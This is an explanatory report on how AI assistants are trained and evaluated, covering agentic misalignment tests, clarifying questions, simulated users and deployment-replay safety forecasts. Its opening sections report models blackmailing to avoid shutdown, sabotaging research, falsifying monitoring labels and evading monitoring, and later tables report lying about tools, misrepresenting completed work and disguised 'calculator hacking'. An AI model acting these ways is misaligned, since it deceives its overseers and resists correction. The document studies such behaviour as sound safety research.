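An assistant may learn in conversation that blackmail is wrong and still resort to it when it has access to somebody's email. In one of the fictional dilemmas Anthropic used to test this, the model handles a company's email, learns that the company is about to shut it down, and discovers an affair it could use as leverage. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

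*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, attributes this mainly to a gap in training. The vast majority of the data that taught Claude 4 models to behave well was ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models that act.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average in three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

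| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

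In the advice conversations, the user is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and the model only has to give advice. Yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. It also improved the model's results on a separate automated audit, which looks for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests but didn't improve the audit results.

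A low rate of misbehavior on the three tests can be misleading if the developer has trained the model on similar cases. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on such dilemmas, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

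The advice was effective because Claude had rewritten each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, training on conversations in the same format left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The conversations were synthetic, so the improvement didn't depend on logged requests. The experiment shows that a model can apply ethical judgement from conversations when it acts. But Claude Sonnet 4 already knew how to use tools, so the experiment doesn't show that conversations can teach a model to recover from a failed command.

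Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from web text in pre-training. That text includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn against people, and a model may treat the dilemma as the start of such a story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

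The researchers also tried making ordinary chat training look more like agentic work. They added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and used longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' messages unchanged. The model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, by a small but significant amount. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

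These experiments used one company's models, mainly its small and mid-sized ones, and a limited set of fictional situations. The problem persists in newer systems. In case studies Anthropic published in July 2026, leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. There is also some evidence from everyday work. An analysis by the research organisation Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found serious attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. An agent can overstate what it has finished without facing any dramatic dilemma, so a perfect score on the blackmail test is little evidence that it will report its work honestly.

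## What does the mismatch mean when a request is ambiguous?

Many logged requests leave out something the assistant needs to know, and assistants nearly always answer without asking for it. Web-derived tasks probably reinforce this habit, because they pair every instruction with an answer. But the way people rate responses also encourages it, and the replies in existing logs rarely ask for missing information either.

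### Why training data rarely contains a clarifying question

A web pipeline keeps an instruction only if a document answers it, so the model never sees an example in which the right response is a question. Some ambiguous instructions still get through. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. A pipeline that found a page about the 1982 film could pair the question with that film's actress. The answer would be accurate, but the pair would teach the model to pick one reading without mentioning the others.

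*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) attributes assistants' habit of answering without asking a question to the way developers collect ratings. Annotators usually judge a single reply, so they can credit an immediate answer but never see the better answer that a question would have led to. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the habit begins earlier, because pre-training text contains so many instructional articles. Neither group tested its explanation by changing the training data, so the contribution of web-derived tasks remains unknown.

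Replacing web-derived tasks with logged conversations wouldn't by itself teach a model to ask what an ambiguous request means. Shaikh and colleagues estimate that assistants in WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat asked for clarification in only about 2% of their turns. A model trained on those replies would also learn to answer straight away.

### Guessing, covering several readings, or asking

The WildChat message about buying a junkyard car that hasn't run since 1975 could be about the price, the paperwork or the engine. An assistant can guess which one the user means, cover all three, or ask.

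Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer about one subject takes 60 seconds to read, and that reading and answering a short question takes 20. After a wrong guess, the user spends 15 seconds typing a correction and 60 reading a second answer. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the expected times in seconds are

Guess: 60 + (1 − p) × 75

Cover all three: 180

Ask: 20 + 60 = 80

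Guessing is faster than asking if the most likely reading has a probability above about 73%. At 50%, guessing takes 97.5 seconds on average and asking takes 80. Covering every reading is slowest, although a user who skims may finish much sooner.

A wrong guess can also do more harm than wasting time. A user who gets good advice about the engine may buy the car before learning that the junkyard has no ownership papers for it. If that harm is as bad as losing another ten minutes, asking is better unless the assistant is at least 97% sure. When the request is for a birthday poem, a wrong guess does little harm, and the user may enjoy the poem anyway.

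Models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that included some requirements and left out others, then checked whether models met the missing ones. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

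These were standing prompts like those developers write for applications, not messages from users. Still, the pattern suggests that an assistant can safely assume someone wants a readable layout, but should be more cautious about guessing their circumstances. Guesses also changed when a model was updated. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

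### How often users leave out something important

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. More than 23% were hard to answer well because they lacked information. For example, one person wrote that a friend barely talks to them anymore and they don't know why. The sample excluded queries of one or two words, which are often the vaguest. Many of the volunteers were also experienced at prompting, so Herlihy and colleagues expect novices to leave out more.

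*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, with over half of 5,000 queries from a commercial assistant lacking critical information. The two estimates come from different users, and the share depends heavily on what counts as critical. For example, "Recommend a laptop" leaves out the budget, but an assistant could still name a good laptop at each of three prices.

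### What assistants do instead of asking

Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each turn in WildChat and Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns and reworded an earlier request in another 5%. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of something the same user had asked in the previous 30 minutes. In 45% of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which may be a way of covering several readings of the request.

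Problems also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns signalled a problem, but after any turn that did, the next had a 30% chance of signalling one too. Some conversations may involve harder tasks, so the first misunderstanding didn't necessarily cause the second.

Shaikh and colleagues report that assistants were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the users. They also examined MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as bookings. Those human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models, but they asked many more follow-up questions. Their users made corrections in only 3% of turns. The researchers' annotators had trouble telling clarifications from follow-ups, so much of the clarifying may have happened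 through follow-up questions.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 WildChat prompts. They trained a model to predict from a user's first message whether they would later have to clear something up, and selected the prompts it classified correctly with the most confidence. One prompt is "I need to remove a heart", which could be about surgery, a drawing or a "like" on social media. The models tested handled 96% of the clear prompts properly but took suitable initiative on only 2% of the others. Their overall accuracy was 23%, below the 33% expected from random responses, because they almost never asked questions.

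Models can often recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on Google searches, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but none requested clarification more than about 5% of the time when answering the same questions. The detection rates partly reflect a tendency to call questions ambiguous, since most models were worse at recognising the clear ones. Models requested clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, perhaps because a passage that contains an answer makes the question look answerable.

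Those were mostly models from 2023 to 2025, but later ones behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues took 250 complete queries and wrote two vaguer versions of each, one that hid the user's goal and one that also hid many of the details. GPT-5.4 asked a question for 1.6% of the first versions and 10.8% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2.4% and 3.6%. All three companies have since released newer models.

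The test counts every immediate answer to a vague query as a mistake, which is sometimes too strict. One query asks for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The version with a hidden goal uses "work on" instead of asking for a summary, but keeps the five bullet points and the economic focus. Most people would guess that the user wants a summary. The vaguest version is only "Help me work on this article", and asking a question is clearly the better response.

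### When the details arrive later

Users often supply missing details in later messages, and models handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents.

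In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. But if the melting comes up last, a model may already have answered three hours, which it then has to abandon.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4o's score on database queries fell from 93.6 to 42.3. In a control test, the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, and scores stayed at 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

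The models mostly became less reliable. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions that they then kept. Repeating all the earlier details in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions.

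The simulated user revealed at most one piece of information per message, whether or not the model asked for more. A model therefore couldn't gain much by asking a good question, so the experiment mainly measures how well models use information that arrives late.

Laban and colleagues think real conversations are harder, because people wander off the subject and may never supply the missing facts. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) criticise the design for the opposite reason in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They found that 36.4% of later user messages in WildChat and another collection of real chats could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. The 39% loss therefore shouldn't be applied to every chat with more than one turn.

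The same underlying weakness did appear in real chats, however. One user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the old method, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the conversation. In tests on four models, including GPT-5.2, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a related fault in frontier models, which may keep following a requirement after the user has dropped it.

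### How datasets made from logs lose their ambiguity

A dataset built from real requests can still end up with unusually clear ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a dataset for studying whether models give varied responses to open-ended requests. The dataset started from 37,426 single-turn English queries from WildChat, each 15 to 200 characters long. GPT-4o revised any unclear or ambiguous queries while sorting them into open-ended and closed-ended ones.

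The prompt they gave GPT-4o is more cautious than that description. It calls for minimal corrections to grammar, spelling and language that keep the original meaning. But even a spelling correction can settle an ambiguity. One example in the prompt changes a request for ideas on "making work commun better" to one about work communication. That is probably right, but the user could have meant the community at work, and the revised query doesn't test whether an assistant would consider that.

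Keeping only single-turn queries also leaves out anything users wrote afterwards to explain themselves. These choices suit a study of variety, since a garbled prompt could produce varied responses just because it is unclear. Some vague requests remain, including one from a person who says their apartment costs about $100 a month and asks how to survive. But the set of 26,070 open-ended queries can't be used to measure how often users are unclear.

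Zhang and colleagues filtered their data much more heavily, although they were studying vagueness. They started with over 100,000 queries and kept 4,930. Their filters removed messages that depended on earlier context and queries with too little detail, which are common forms of real ambiguity. They then deleted information from the remaining complete queries to make them ambiguous, so they knew exactly what each imaginary user wanted. But real users don't write a complete request and then delete phrases from it. Only about 6% of the remaining queries asked the assistant to create something or carry out a task, so the results are weak evidence about ambiguity in writing and editing.

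### Simulated users are too helpful

Developers need someone to answer an assistant's questions during training and testing, and usually have another model play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained as assistants are bad at this. They are too orderly and cooperative, and they rarely end the conversation. Models that were better assistants were also worse at simulating users.

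Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. An ordinary assistant learns to predict its reply a(t) from the conversation so far. Their model, UserLM-8b, learns

p(u(t) | g, u(1), a(1), …, a(t − 1))

where u(t) is the user's next message and g is a short description of the user's goal. The description leaves out the details, so the model has to decide how to word the request and when to reveal more. It also learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

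On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an ordinary assistant of the same size. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. Roughly, UserLM-8b was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely options, compared with 36 for the assistant.

GPT-4o succeeded on 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but on only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. It probably is, but the lower score doesn't prove it, because a small model can also make an assistant fail by garbling a requirement in a way that few people would.

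*ChatBench* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing simulated users with people who answered the same questions with an AI's help. A simulator that had not been trained on human data failed to reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training it on people's conversations with the AI brought its results closer to theirs.

*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives measurements for users imitating those in WildChat:

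| User | Average turns per conversation | Average words per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real WildChat users | 4.3 | 113 |
| Model told to play a user with a personality and goal | 7.9 | 75 |
| Model told to play a user in a given scenario | 8.6 | 68 |
| Model trained on users' messages | 3.6 | 86 |

The models prompted to play a user continued conversations for about twice as long as people did and wrote shorter messages. The trained model was closer to people on both measures but ended conversations slightly too early. An assistant that practises with a simulated user that stays in the conversation longer than people would may learn that it can always ask another question.

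Suh and colleagues found that practising with a simulator trained on users' messages produces a better assistant. But such a simulator still copies a particular group of people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces a successor to UserLM that was trained on WildChat-4.8M, so its simulated users share that dataset's bias towards developers and heavy users. The paper also warns that simulators trained on logs may repeat private information from them. If developers reward a simulator for fooling a fixed detector of artificial conversations, the simulator can learn to exploit the detector's weaknesses and become less natural.

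### Teaching a model when to ask

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask questions if it needs to. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B and compared it with a training method that takes later turns into account. For each training request, a model proposed several possible questions, a simulated user answered them, and the researchers recorded which missing details each answer revealed. They then scored each question q:

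R(q) = α × min(new details, cap) + V(q)

The first term rewards useful information, up to a limit. V(q) is the average value of the conversations that follow. Each conversation's value depends on how well it eventually covers the user's full request, minus a penalty for each extra turn. A question can therefore score well because of an improvement that appears several turns later. Training favours questions that score better than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation.

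| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks about complete queries | Asks when the goal is vague | Asks when goal and details are vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Told to ask if needed | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Trained on later turns | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

The instruction made the model ask clarifying questions more often, but hardly more selectively. It asked about complete queries slightly more often than about those with a vague goal. Suppose 23% of requests lack something critical, as in OpenAssistant, and each model treats them like the vaguest queries in this test. About 75% of the instructed model's questions would then be unnecessary, compared with 16% of the trained model's.

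The skill transferred only partly. On the ambiguous search questions in AmbigQA, the trained model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. That is better than GPT-5.4's 5.1% but far below the model's rate of about 90% on queries like those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit because the simulated user answered every relevant question.

Training can also help when users give details late. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that takes a model's own responses to full instructions and trains the model to produce them when the same information arrives in pieces. The method largely closed the gap between the two settings for five models, although the test had only about 100 instructions per task.

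Graders need the missing context as well. A grader who sees only "recommend a laptop" can't tell whether an expensive gaming machine is a good suggestion. Zhang and colleagues' grader compares the final response with the complete request. If P is the share of the response's specifics that the request supports and R is the share of the user's requirements that the response covers, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

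Suppose the user had five requirements, and the response covers three and adds one false assumption. Then P is 3/4, R is 3/5 and the score is 0.67. Under this rule, a confident guess loses marks for what it gets wrong, so asking a question that prevents the mistake becomes worthwhile. For a logged request, however, what the user wanted may be unknown. Later messages sometimes reveal it, so they are worth keeping in the dataset.

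### Do users mind being asked?

People may find questions annoying, especially if they came for a quick answer. Herlihy and colleagues count the user's effort as a disadvantage of asking questions, and distinguish a short clarification of up to three questions from what they call interrogation. They consider it irrational for a user to answer an unlimited series of questions. But their experiments, like those of Zhang and colleagues, used simulated users, so they can't show how much irritation a real person will tolerate.

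Asking more often isn't necessarily better. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, but Claude's occasional single questions were more effective. Other differences between the models could explain this.

Clarifying questions also raise privacy concerns. Someone who asks about tailbone pain may not want to give their age, weight and medical history to a company. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what an assistant may ask and giving users a clear way to decline. An assistant could do this by giving its best general answer first, then asking only for the detail that would change it most.

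The objection also has to be weighed against the clarifying that users already do. In the logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, people spent nearly a quarter of their turns correcting the assistant or repeating themselves after reading an answer they couldn't use. A clarifying question would have prevented some of those turns, though not all.

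## Should evaluations be built on web text or on logged requests?

The better source depends on what the test is for. Tests built from web text are cheap to run and good at ranking models on questions with known answers. Replaying logged conversations with a new model gives better estimates of how often an assistant will misbehave in ordinary use. Neither reliably finds very rare but serious failures, so developers also need tests that are deliberately unlike normal use.

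### Turning web queries into a test

Ni and colleagues built MixEval to resemble web queries, but all its questions come from 18 existing benchmarks. Queries found on the web have no agreed answers, so a program can't mark a model's responses to them. The benchmark questions already had answers, so Ni and colleagues pooled them, computed an embedding for every query and question, and matched each query with the most similar question.

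More than half of the test's 4,000 questions come from TriviaQA and MMLU. The questions cover subjects similar to those of web queries, but they keep their original wording and format, and none is a request for a letter or a second opinion on a draft.

Ni and colleagues also made a harder version, MixEval-Hard, with 1,000 questions. They gave each question i a difficulty score

ξ(i) = Σ μ(j) × w(i, j)

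where w(i, j) is 1 if model j got the question wrong and 0 otherwise, and μ(j) is that model's overall accuracy. A mistake by a strong model therefore counts for more than a mistake by a weak one. Questions with high scores were more likely to enter the hard version, but the selection procedure rejected choices that would have moved the mix of topics too far from that of the full test.

In 2024, model rankings on MixEval had a correlation of 0.93 with rankings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and MixEval-Hard reached 0.96. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. Ni and colleagues estimate that collecting enough votes to rank one model costs about $2,936, while running MixEval takes 6% of the time and money needed to run MMLU. Matching benchmark questions to users' web queries seems to matter, because random questions drawn from the same benchmarks in the same proportions gave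 a much lower correlation.

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the models differ greatly in ability, as these did, and there can still be large disagreements about individual models. For example, Chatbot Arena's users ranked Claude 3 Haiku above Mistral-Large, but Haiku scored 7.5 points lower on MixEval-Hard. Chatbot Arena isn't a neutral standard either, since many of its visitors came to test models.

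Models' MixEval scores before instruction tuning and preference training had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores afterward. Ni and colleagues infer that users may care more about abilities from pre-training than about anything that later stages add. But the result could also mean that questions with short, fixed answers barely measure what the later stages change, such as whether an assistant flatters people or asks for a missing detail. MixEval could then be a poor guide to which model gives better personal advice, even if it ranks models' knowledge well.

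### Hard prompts from chat logs

WildBench and Arena-Hard use messages that people sent to chatbots, drawn from WildChat and Chatbot Arena respectively. Both benchmarks keep the users' wording and include open-ended requests, which MixEval can't do. The messages have no answer key, so a model judge grades the responses. Strong judges are expensive, which limits how many prompts a test can include.

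Sheahan and Carroll note that benchmarks made from WildChat typically consist of small sets of difficult prompts. Difficult prompts separate strong models better than easy ones do, but choosing them changes the mix of requests. Ni and colleagues mapped the topics of Arena-Hard and found a pronounced bias towards technical subjects, which they attribute to how its makers selected hard prompts.

This effect can be large. Suppose 20% of logged requests are technical, and a selection rule classifies 30% of those as hard but only 5% of the others. Technical requests then make up 60% of the hard set, three times their share of the log. A developer who used that set to choose a general assistant would be choosing mostly on technical performance.

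Ni and colleagues didn't map WildBench, so its mix of topics may have shifted less. MixEval-Hard also shows that a test can become harder without its topics changing much, if its makers check for topic changes as they select questions.

### Common uses without a benchmark

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, examined which common uses of assistants have a benchmark. They sorted tasks from a survey of Danish workers into six uses, then applied the same six labels to the 100 most frequent work tasks in about four million Claude.ai prompts. Those 100 tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts. For each use, they looked for a suitable benchmark among those that seven AI companies reported, and searched more widely if they found none.

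| Use | Share of usage in the top 100 tasks | Where they found a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Companies' reports |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | Nowhere |
| Generation of new text or ideas | 25.5% | Wider search |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Companies' reports |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Companies' reports |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | Nowhere |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can belong to several uses. For example, Miller and Tang count correcting errors in software as both technical assistance and reviewing work. SWE-bench tests that task, which weakens the most striking result, that no benchmark covers reviewing work. But the benchmarks that companies reported didn't test editing or critiquing the user's own text, which is among the most common uses of ChatGPT.

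The benchmarks can also cover a use less fully than the table suggests. For summarisation, Miller and Tang prefer MRCR, which plants similar pieces of information in a long artificial text and checks whether a model retrieves the right one. That is a useful test, but a poor measure of whether a summary is good. Miller and Tang also drew their six uses from descriptions of jobs, so the table couldn't have included a request for comfort after a quarrel.

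### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer with a large log can replay conversations from it instead of turning it into a small benchmark. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often the model will misbehave.

The method starts with a random sample of user messages from conversations with an older model. For each message, a program deletes everything that came after it in the conversation, and the new model writes the next response.

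Next, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. The researchers add any that matter to their list and fix the grading instructions for every category. A model judge then checks each response. If K of N responses show a certain misbehaviour, the forecast rate is

r = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the sample contains no cases. After the release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model, which gives the actual rate. The researchers express the error as a factor:

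E = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 cases per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to track 20 categories of disallowed content, such as hate, and dishonest or misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

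| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple was very accurate. For emotional reliance, the forecast was for a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. But the audit would have discovered it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

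### Do the forecasts beat simpler methods?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. To judge this result, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods.

OpenAI's existing test used challenging prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the actual rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the challenging prompts predicted 7.

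Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, so it couldn't predict a change in either direction and needs replacing. In the other ten cases, replaying was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times, so replaying still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

The other simple method assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replaying was no better than this, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them until after the release.

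OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, but the researchers registered only the first set before the release. They then improved their procedure and registered a second set after the release, before looking at the actual rates. The second set initially beat the forecasts from challenging prompts convincingly (p = 0.006, meaning a result this strong would be unlikely if the methods were equally good). After the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had calculated the challenging-prompt forecasts, the p-value rose to 0.047, which is much weaker evidence.

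To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the actual rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less, since the largest error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect simulation. This is encouraging for anyone who uses logs in testing, because engineers can reduce the larger source of error by improving the simulation.

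A random sample also can't measure failures that no category covers. The 20 categories leave out failing to ask when a request is unclear and taking the user's side too readily in a quarrel. The closest they come is asking for needless confirmation or clarification, and encouraging emotional reliance. Each replay also stops after one response, so it doesn't test what the model does after a user answers a clarifying question or continues an argument for another ten messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts covered only the misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks.

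### The same method with a public log

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace them. They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final responses to a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A model judge graded the responses in 19 categories. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with OpenAI's estimates of the actual rates, which came from at least about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations per model.

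Williams and colleagues report that, for the three newest models, the WildChat forecasts differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. That is surprisingly close for a log that was two to three years old and came from a different website.

Individual forecasts can be much further off. Across all five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 is consistent with an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

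The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65. This is partly because the rates span four orders of magnitude, and almost any sample of conversations would contain more made-up facts than extremist propaganda. Ranking the models within a single category is harder. The average rank correlation was 0.57, and Williams and colleagues found that they could use WildChat to identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use these forecasts to decide what to investigate, but probably not to choose between two similar models.

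The forecasts were worst for the six categories connected with agentic use, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the error was 37 times larger for these six, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. An error factor can't be lower than 1, so an error 37 times larger would have to be at least 37. Yet the average was only 3.6 across the eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include all six. A second measure of error was also significantly worse for the six, so the forecasts probably are worse there, but the figure of 37 isn't reliable.

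Outside auditors face another obstacle because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and some categories of misaligned behaviour are harder to detect without it. Concealed uncertainty, for example, is easier to detect when the reasoning contains doubts that the answer leaves out. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only modestly, from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

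### Why WildChat agrees with an artificial test

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by sending them 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses made-up conversations with many turns to test for high-stakes misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight.

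The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973, and they ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. This is odd, because very few of the WildChat conversations could have prompted a model to resist oversight. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the test on public logs agrees with Petri. Ordinary conversations may show a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, an inexpensive test on public logs would provide information about dangerous situations. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on common faults, such as making up facts or complying too readily. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and neither ranking would reveal much about rare,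 dangerous behaviour. They don't know which explanation is right.

The models' release dates may explain some of the agreement too. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, and any two tests whose scores rise over time will rank old and new models similarly. Agreement among models released in the same few months would be stronger evidence.

An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same order for all 15 models, but o3 is another OpenAI model and could share that preference. They also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates.

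### How often, or how badly?

People disagree about test design partly because they have different aims. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum version of OpenAI's announcement, argues that safety tests should be forecasts that developers check after release, "not just obstacle courses". Developers need requests in their natural proportions to make a forecast, but to find out whether a model would ever help plan an attack, they need to ask it in many different ways, even if almost no user asks for such help.

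Scores on difficult prompts are poor predictors of how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the company's challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, responded unsafely to 8.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content involving minors, but the rate in ChatGPT was about 9 in 100,000 responses, more than 900 times lower.

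A perfect score can also hide failures that occur in actual use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In ChatGPT, the failure rate fell only slightly, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. Apparently, the new model had learned to handle the kinds of prompts that earlier models failed on, while users kept finding others that it couldn't handle.

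A random sample has the opposite weakness. If a failure occurs in a share r of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in N responses is

1 − (1 − r)^N

In a sample of 100,000 responses, a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. One that occurs once in ten million has only a 1% chance, and a million responses would raise that to only 10%. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. But ChatGPT handles two billion messages a day, so a failure in one response out of ten million would happen about 200 times a day. If those 200 responses contained a recipe for a weapon, they would matter far more than thousands that overstate the model's confidence.

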